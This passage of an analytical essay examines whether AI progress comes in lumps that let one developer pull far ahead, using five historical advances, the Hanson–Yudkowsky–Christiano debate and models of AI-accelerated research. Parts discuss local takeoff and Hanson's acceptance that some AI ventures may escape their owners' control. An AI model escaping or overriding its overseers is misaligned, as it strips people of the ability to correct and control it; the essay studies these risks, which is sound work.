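Better methods explain only a small part of that saving. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, so it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in 173 days. Either Moonshot got the remaining factor of seven from other sources, or the estimate for GPT-5 is too high. Distillation could account for a several-fold reduction, and better engineering for some of the rest.

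The compute used to train open models has also grown slowly. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and K2.5 used 1.7 times as much 13 months later. Compute across the field grows fourfold a year, which would have meant an increase of about four and a half times over the same period. American export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, are an obvious cause. They have also pushed Chinese laboratories to design models that need less compute, so some of the slow growth may reflect greater efficiency.

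Closed laboratories also earn more money to spend on chips. Tom's Hardware reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of models, had open weights in August 2026. But closed providers took 96 per cent of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. Open models may have a larger share of revenue now, but they are much cheaper, so they would earn far less even if they were used equally. Artificial Analysis found that an average task cost $0.95 with Kimi K3, an open model, and $2.75 with Fable, a closed one.

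In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert expects American closed laboratories to draw clearly ahead, though he accepts that recent open models are very capable. He is sceptical about the effect of distillation, so he is unlikely to be playing down Chinese engineering. In another Interconnects article, he argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". On this view, an open model can match the previous leading model on every existing benchmark and still be unable to do the work that customers have just started paying for.

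Restricted releases could widen the gap further by making distillation harder, but they also drive customers away. Hindustan Times notes that the American government's unpredictable decisions about access to Fable and Sol have encouraged companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models.

### Reasons to expect a narrower one

Compute has not determined the order as strictly as these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5. K2.5 scored slightly higher six months later. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative too, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion that a company can use far more compute than a rival and gain only a short lead.

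Moonshot has also moved to much larger models. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, nearly three times as many as DeepSeek-V3 uses. At the usual six operations per parameter used, each training token takes nearly three times as much compute. Moonshot evidently found enough chips for this despite the export controls.

Chinese chips may make the controls less effective. On the day Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that its Ascend processors could run the model (IT之家's *华为宣布昇腾 0 Day 支持 Kimi K3.1 Pro 推理部署，2.8 万亿级 MoE 模型能力再进阶* (2026)). The chip designer Moore Threads followed two days later (IT之家's *Day-0 支持*). Both announcements concern running a finished model, which is easier than training one but accounts for a growing share of the work. If laboratories can use Chinese chips to serve customers and generate the many answers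 that reinforcement learning requires, they can reserve their scarce Nvidia processors for the rest of training.

Important open models now also come from outside China. Amazon's Ergo is on Raschka's chart, and the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released those of K3.1 Pro. With more developers releasing open models, it is more likely that one of those models will be close to the frontier.

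On the other hand, developers of strong open models have become less generous with them. According to @IT, RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights had generally grown, and that the reasons for the delay had shifted from safety reviews to business. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to K3 than to K2. If this continues, open weights could fall further behind even if the companies that make them keep up with the leaders.

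### Unreleased models

All of these lags compare release dates, but a laboratory can use its own model as soon as it has trained it. The real difference between two laboratories is

internal lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose a follower releases an equal model four months after the leader. If the leader had held its model back for six months and the follower for one, the leader really had the capability nine months earlier.

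In most cases, the leader probably waits longer than its followers to release a new model. It has more to lose from a dangerous or embarrassing release, and it can wait while its existing model is still the best. A follower has good reason to release quickly because its model loses value every week. The gaps between public releases therefore tend to understate how far ahead the leader is.

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and credited an unreleased model. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Nobody outside the company could use the model when the manuscripts appeared, so it could not affect any index of released models. The model had evidently been in use for some time, since writing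 and formalising hundreds of papers takes more than a day.

The manuscripts don't show how far ahead OpenAI was in other subjects. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, as o1's uneven gains had shown. Competitors may also have had similar systems. Epoch AI's table includes an AI "co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind presented in May 2026 but had not released. Outsiders can't estimate OpenAI's internal lead without knowing when it finished its model and what Google had on that date, and both companies keep such dates private.

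## What the five cases say about the argument from distributed innovation

Hanson's argument works if most advances are small, or if large ones spread before one team can use them to get far ahead. At least two of the five advances were large by Hanson's standard. All five spread, although one took more than two years to reach an open-weight model.

| Advance | Size of the jump | Rival's equal result | Equal open-weight model | Main route of spread | What the originator kept |
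|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up | A year at most | Little more than a year | Published method and code | Know-how, which Google bought |
| Transformer, 2017 | 2 BLEU points; a 7- to 350-fold saving in compute, depending on estimate and scale | No delay, since the code was public | 16 months (Google's own BERT) | Published method and code | Staff, data and chips |
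| GPT-3, 2020 | Over 100 times larger than GPT-2 | 7 to 19 months | More than 29 months | New training runs based on a published design | The weights |
| Human feedback, 2022 | Raters preferred a model to one over 100 times larger | 1 month for the method, 104 days for a public product | Up to 20 months after ChatGPT | Papers, and staff who changed employers | The largest audience |
| o1, 2024 | From 9% to 74% on a mathematics contest | 130 days | 130 days | Rivals' own methods, once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked | Its training details and a better model, o3 |

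Cost explains the speed of replication better than secrecy does. GPT-3 took the longest to match, although OpenAI had published its design, and o1 spread quickly despite its hidden training method. Rivals to GPT-3, and later to GPT-4, had to pay for a huge new training run, while the other advances were cheap to reproduce or could be added to an existing model.

### Were the advances small?

Hanson's direct test was whether a better design makes a system 10 or 100 times as good. The transformer passes if judged by the compute it saved at 2023 budgets, and human feedback passes if judged by the size of the model it could replace. Both fail on other reasonable measures, since the transformer improved translation by two points and human feedback slightly lowered some benchmark scores. AlexNet and o1 fall short of a tenfold improvement on every measure in the earlier sections, and GPT-3 was mainly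 a larger version of a known design.

Hanson also said that two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence than AlphaGo Zero alone. The transformer came out four months before AlphaGo Zero, so anyone who counts both as large advances already has two in a row. In the invented example from the first section, two such advances multiplied the odds that a field is unusually lumpy by four. By the same factor, a reader who had put the chance that AI is unusually lumpy at 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) would raise it to 31 per cent (odds of 4 to 9). That is a substantial change, but ordinary progress is still the more likely explanation.

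The later advances add less than three independent cases would, because GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1 are all transformers and so partly show the same idea working at larger scales. In Hanson's comparison with earthquakes, they would be something like aftershocks, which seismologists expect after a large earthquake.

Hanson's citation test, proposed on his blog Overcoming Bias, avoids hand-picked examples. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its few most important papers should receive a larger share of citations than the top papers in other fields do. Hanson expected that they would not. He later noted that researchers might cite the best paper in a field because it is the best, whether it is 10 per cent better than the next or ten times better. Fields whose advances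 differed greatly in size would then have identical citation curves. Hanson thought this unlikely, but if it were true, the test could not show whether machine learning is unusually lumpy.

ChatGPT did not change Robin Hanson's mind. In *AI Risk Again*, published on Overcoming Bias in March 2023, he wrote that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy, which is why the economy's doubling time has been fairly steady. He made exceptions for the human, farming and industrial revolutions, which each probably came from a single underlying innovation, but he noted that large parts of the world of the time grew together in each case. This version of the argument can still hold if there is a very large advance in AI, as long as no single project has it alone.

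Hanson added a few days later that a next-word predictor with human ability could take off only if it were also very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI system. That was a reasonable objection to the ChatGPT of 2023, but it gets weaker as models become better at research.

His estimate that the full scenario is very unlikely also depends on combining several rare conditions. A comment on *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) objects that two of them, a very lumpy advance and one that improves abilities broadly, tend to occur together. Suppose the third condition is that the technique stays secret, and each condition has a one-in-ten chance. All three would occur together one time in 1,000 if they were independent, but one time in 100 if the first two always occurred together. The transformer supports the objection, because a single design improved translation, writing,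 programming and much else. The five cases did not meet the third condition, because none of the techniques stayed secret.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on trend breaks

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on human feedback, offers a different argument for smooth progress. He expects AI to transform the economy quickly, but he thinks world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this view at length online.

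Yudkowsky mainly objected that a design with 95 per cent of the necessary technology may have far less than 95 per cent of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques, yet in his view it broke the trend in Go.

He also used the example of a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is 0.999, a thousand neutrons die out almost completely over 10,000 generations, because 0.999^10,000 is about 1/22,000. If it is 1.001, they multiply to about 22 million. Two nearly identical reactors can therefore produce completely different results if one is just below the threshold and the other is just above it.

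Christiano replied that such jumps are rare where people have already spent heavily, because the leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit". A single project may leap forward when it learns a trick it had missed, but the best project in the field seldom can. He attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. Even then, he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress at the earlier rate. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asked whether neural networks would stand out at all on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

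Yudkowsky answered that inventors often succeed in areas close to the ones that get most of the money. The Wright brothers worked at a time of heavy spending on transport. Many companies were investing billions in software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but no other medium-sized team with similar hardware was trying to build the same thing. By this argument, the amount of money in a field matters less than whether two well-funded teams are trying the same approach.

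AlexNet and GPT-3 fit Yudkowsky's description. Nobody had entered a deep network in the ImageNet contest before 2012, and Google had more money than OpenAI but did not spend it on a model like GPT-3. Christiano can also explain AlexNet, since a couple of students with two graphics cards could win only because nobody had spent much on the approach. GPT-3 is harder for him to explain, unless language models count as a separate field that still had little money in 2020. But he could give that reply to almost any surprise, because a field defined narrowly enough always has few people in it.

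The changes in leadership since 2024 support Christiano more clearly. Several companies now spend billions on the same kind of model, and each new leader has beaten the last only narrowly. o1 is a partial exception because it made a very large gain in mathematics even though several companies were already spending heavily, but other laboratories were already close to the idea.

The two also disagreed about transformers. Yudkowsky asked whether adding them to graphs of performance against model size would produce a jump. Christiano expected little of one, because transformers had helped significantly but not hugely compared with making models larger. Yudkowsky then suggested that a dangerous technology might at first bring no big gain on existing tasks, but improve much faster with scale on tasks that few people were studying yet. Gundlach and colleagues later found much the same pattern in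 the transformer itself, whose advantage over the older design grew with scale. Christiano was right that there was no great jump in 2017, but the transformer's small initial advantage was a poor predictor of how large it would become.

A few weeks later, in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero as a counterexample. The program reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this result, if genuine, falsified Christiano's view because DeepMind had already worked hard on the problem. DeepMind's earlier effort makes EfficientZero a better counterexample than AlphaGo. But learning Atari games quickly had little commercial value, so the case does not test what happens when many companies compete for a large market.

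*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that technologies usually improve steadily because they combine many small inventions and work tolerably well without some of them. Guns, for example, improved gradually from the arquebus to the rifle. It argues that sudden jumps tend to occur when so few people are working on a problem that one team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as with aircraft, or when nothing works until every part is in place, as with nuclear weapons. None of the five AI advances had a threshold like the one in a nuclear bomb. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, still worked, though less well.

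AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly finds that large jumps are extremely rare across technologies. It finds no convincing reason to expect more of them in AI, though it leaves the question open. AlexNet's jump of a few years' progress falls within the ordinary range on this measure.

Competitors' heavy spending does not always remove a leader's advantage, however. Christiano predicted in 2021 that Nvidia's high profit margins and its lead would not last. Five years later, Nvidia still dominated the market for AI chips. Yudkowsky had pointed to a similar case, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, which kept an advantage although its competitors could also invest billions. Leads in chips may last longer because a competitor has to build factories or persuade customers to change their software, while a rival AI laboratory can start from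 published research and rented computers.

### Who caught up

The five advances spread to other laboratories, but much less widely than Hanson describes. He expects progress to depend on a great many builders and users, so that each AI company remains a small part of the world economy. The 2013 ImageNet contest came close to this, with 24 teams and a winning entry by one person. By 2026, a handful of companies were building the best closed models, and perhaps ten others were releasing open-weight models close behind them.

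The companies with the most compute also produced most of the large advances in language models. Epoch AI lists the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models as work by OpenAI or Google. Laboratories use most of their compute on experiments, so it helps with invention as well as with training finished models. The leading companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

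Small groups can still copy some breakthroughs. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that only DeepMind had known how to put together AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But Epoch AI notes that a small academic team, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing it within seven months. AlphaFold 2 was much smaller than a frontier language model, so this shows that expertise can spread quickly when compute is not the obstacle.

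Hanson's reassurance about control depends on how concentrated AI development is. He accepts that some future AI ventures will escape their owners' control, much as generals sometimes overthrow governments. He thinks humans would still do well if each venture were a small part of the world. Losing control of one company would be far more serious if there were ten important companies than if there were ten thousand.

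A few companies could also stay close to one another while outgrowing everyone else. Christiano's scenario allows for something like this. He noted that Google was already about 1 per cent of the American economy and imagined Google and its peers reaching 10 to 20 per cent. If those companies quickly caught up with one another, that would prevent a local takeoff in the strict sense, but it would do little for anyone outside the group.

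Concentration can also come from lumpy tasks, which Hanson separates from lumpy innovation in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Overcoming Bias, February 2019). He was discussing Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, who had argued that AI would be safer as many narrow services, often from separate firms, because a system with a narrow task has little reason to take over the world. The industry has instead produced general models that translate, write programs and answer medical questions. One company controls such a model even if many small improvements went into it.

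Governments can enforce rules on a dozen developers more easily than on millions, at least until open-weight models give many more people the same abilities.

### Publication and selection

AlexNet and the transformer spread along with their code, at a time when researchers published almost everything. If publication were the only reason rivals caught up quickly, we could infer little from these cases about today's secretive companies. But rivals also caught up quickly with o1, without a published method to follow, so publication can't be the whole explanation. Movement of staff, access to models and parallel research also mattered.

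All the later originators still revealed important information by announcing that their approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon achieved after the first had shown it was possible. A company seeking a local takeoff would have reason to hide even the fact that its approach worked. For GPT-3, Rethink Priorities estimated that complete secrecy would have delayed replication by only about another six months.

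Another possible objection is that Hanson's citation test covers only published work. A reply in the comments on Overcoming Bias is that people who call progress lumpy themselves point to published results, so the test can fairly use them too. This is a good answer to those people, but a local takeoff would probably depend on an unpublished result, which nobody could cite.

The five cases closely match the list of main discoveries behind modern language models in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. Its four entries since 2010 are deep learning, the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback, and step-by-step reasoning, so only GPT-3 is missing. But choosing famous breakthroughs creates other problems. Both lists leave out thousands of minor improvements, which makes progress look lumpier than it was. They also leave out anything a company discovered and kept secret, which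 makes advances seem to spread more reliably than they do.

Five cases are also very few. If each major advance had a 45 per cent chance of staying with its originator for several years, the chance that all five would spread sooner would be 0.55^5, or about 5 per cent. A chance much above 45 per cent is therefore hard to believe, but a chance of 10 or 20 per cent easily fits the record. Even this weak conclusion assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody chose them because they had spread.

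The changes of leader since 2024 are some evidence against important hidden advances. If one company had a much better secret method and used it in its products, it should have held a large lead for longer than its compute could explain, and no company has. This evidence doesn't rule out a method that a company uses only internally or has only just found.

No historical record can include the outcome that worries Yudkowsky most. In a podcast quoted on Hanson's blog, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind short of the world ending, and Hanson's answer included the citation test. Asking for evidence in advance is fair, but both men would expect to see a long series of advances without a takeoff before a takeoff happened.

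### AI that speeds up its owner's research

The five cases are a poor guide if AI begins to do much of the work of improving AI. None of the advances made its originator's research many times faster, so a lead of a few months amounted to only a few months of ordinary progress.

Suppose capability, measured for example by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months. A leader that is four months ahead then leads by a factor of 2^(4/4) = 2. If AI makes the leader's research five times faster, its capability doubles every 0.8 months. If the lag is still four months, the lead grows to a factor of 2^(4/0.8) = 2⁵ = 32. Measuring only the lag in months would not reveal this increase.

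One reply is that AI will also speed up the followers' research. How much this helps them depends on when it happens. The table shows how far ahead the leader is in three cases, starting from when it becomes five times faster.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Follower never speeds up | Follower speeds up on reaching the level at which the leader did | Both speed up at once |
|---|---|---|---|
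| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 32 | 2 |

If a follower gets the same help four months later, the lead stops growing but does not shrink. To keep the factor at 2, the follower would have to speed up at the same time as the leader, and the lag would then be only 0.8 months, or about 24 days. Epoch AI suggests three months as a typical length for a new training run. A follower that waited to see each advance before copying it could not stay within 24 days unless training also became much faster, although a rival already working on the same idea might.

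Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a leader and a follower develop AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted to know how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause development, but his equations also apply to a race. The follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the ideas and methods that the follower learns from the leader. Here the diffusion rate, δ, is 0.106 a month, so diffusion alone would close about a tenth of the gap each month. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI makes research more productive for both sides. With the same compute, research is ten times as productive at capability 1 as at 0, and growing compute speeds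 it up further.

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader, a gap of only 0.058 in capability. The leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and covers the second half of that range in about the last three months. In a rough numerical solution of the equations, the follower is at about 0.35 when the leader reaches 1. The leader passed 0.35 about five months earlier, so the follower has sped up enough to shorten the time lag slightly. But the leader has still pulled far ahead, and the gap in capability has grown about elevenfold, to roughly 0.65.

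The model also shows how much a follower might depend on what it learns from the leader. If the leader stopped at the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because diffusion weakens as the gap closes. Gan derives a simple formula for a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed a:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δ × initial gap/a

The ratio u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment the leader stops. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, u must be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 per cent, of the follower's initial progress. The full model gives 81 per cent. Without diffusion, the follower in the full model would need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12.

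Most of these numbers are assumptions. The six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 81 per cent follows from them. Nobody has measured diffusion in this way. The results also depend heavily on compute. Gan calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months, instead of 12, to catch a leader that had stopped.

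Christiano would object to the worked illustration's assumption that the leader becomes five times faster all at once. He thinks that if an AI could take off in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done so in a month. He expects AI to make research slightly faster at first, then twice as fast, with rivals having similar systems at each stage. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change crosses a threshold. Gan's model has no such threshold, yet its leader still gains a large lead. Smooth progress can therefore make the danger easier to foresee without keeping competitors close together.

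Evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its developers' research is limited. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected this to change within a few years. This was an informed impression, not a measurement, and models have improved since. Epoch AI explained in the same article that the companies with the most compute would benefit most, because they can run more copies of the best models on their own research. But experiments also need chips, so a laboratory whose AI proposes five times as many ideas may not be able to test them five times as fast.

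No developer has yet pulled far ahead in released models, and the best closed models remain very close to one another. Open models have fallen somewhat further behind on private tests since R1. We would expect this if AI were helping the leaders more, but larger chip budgets could have the same effect.

A research advantage would probably appear first inside a laboratory, where staff can use a new model for months before customers do. The time between training and release therefore matters more now than it did for any of the five advances.
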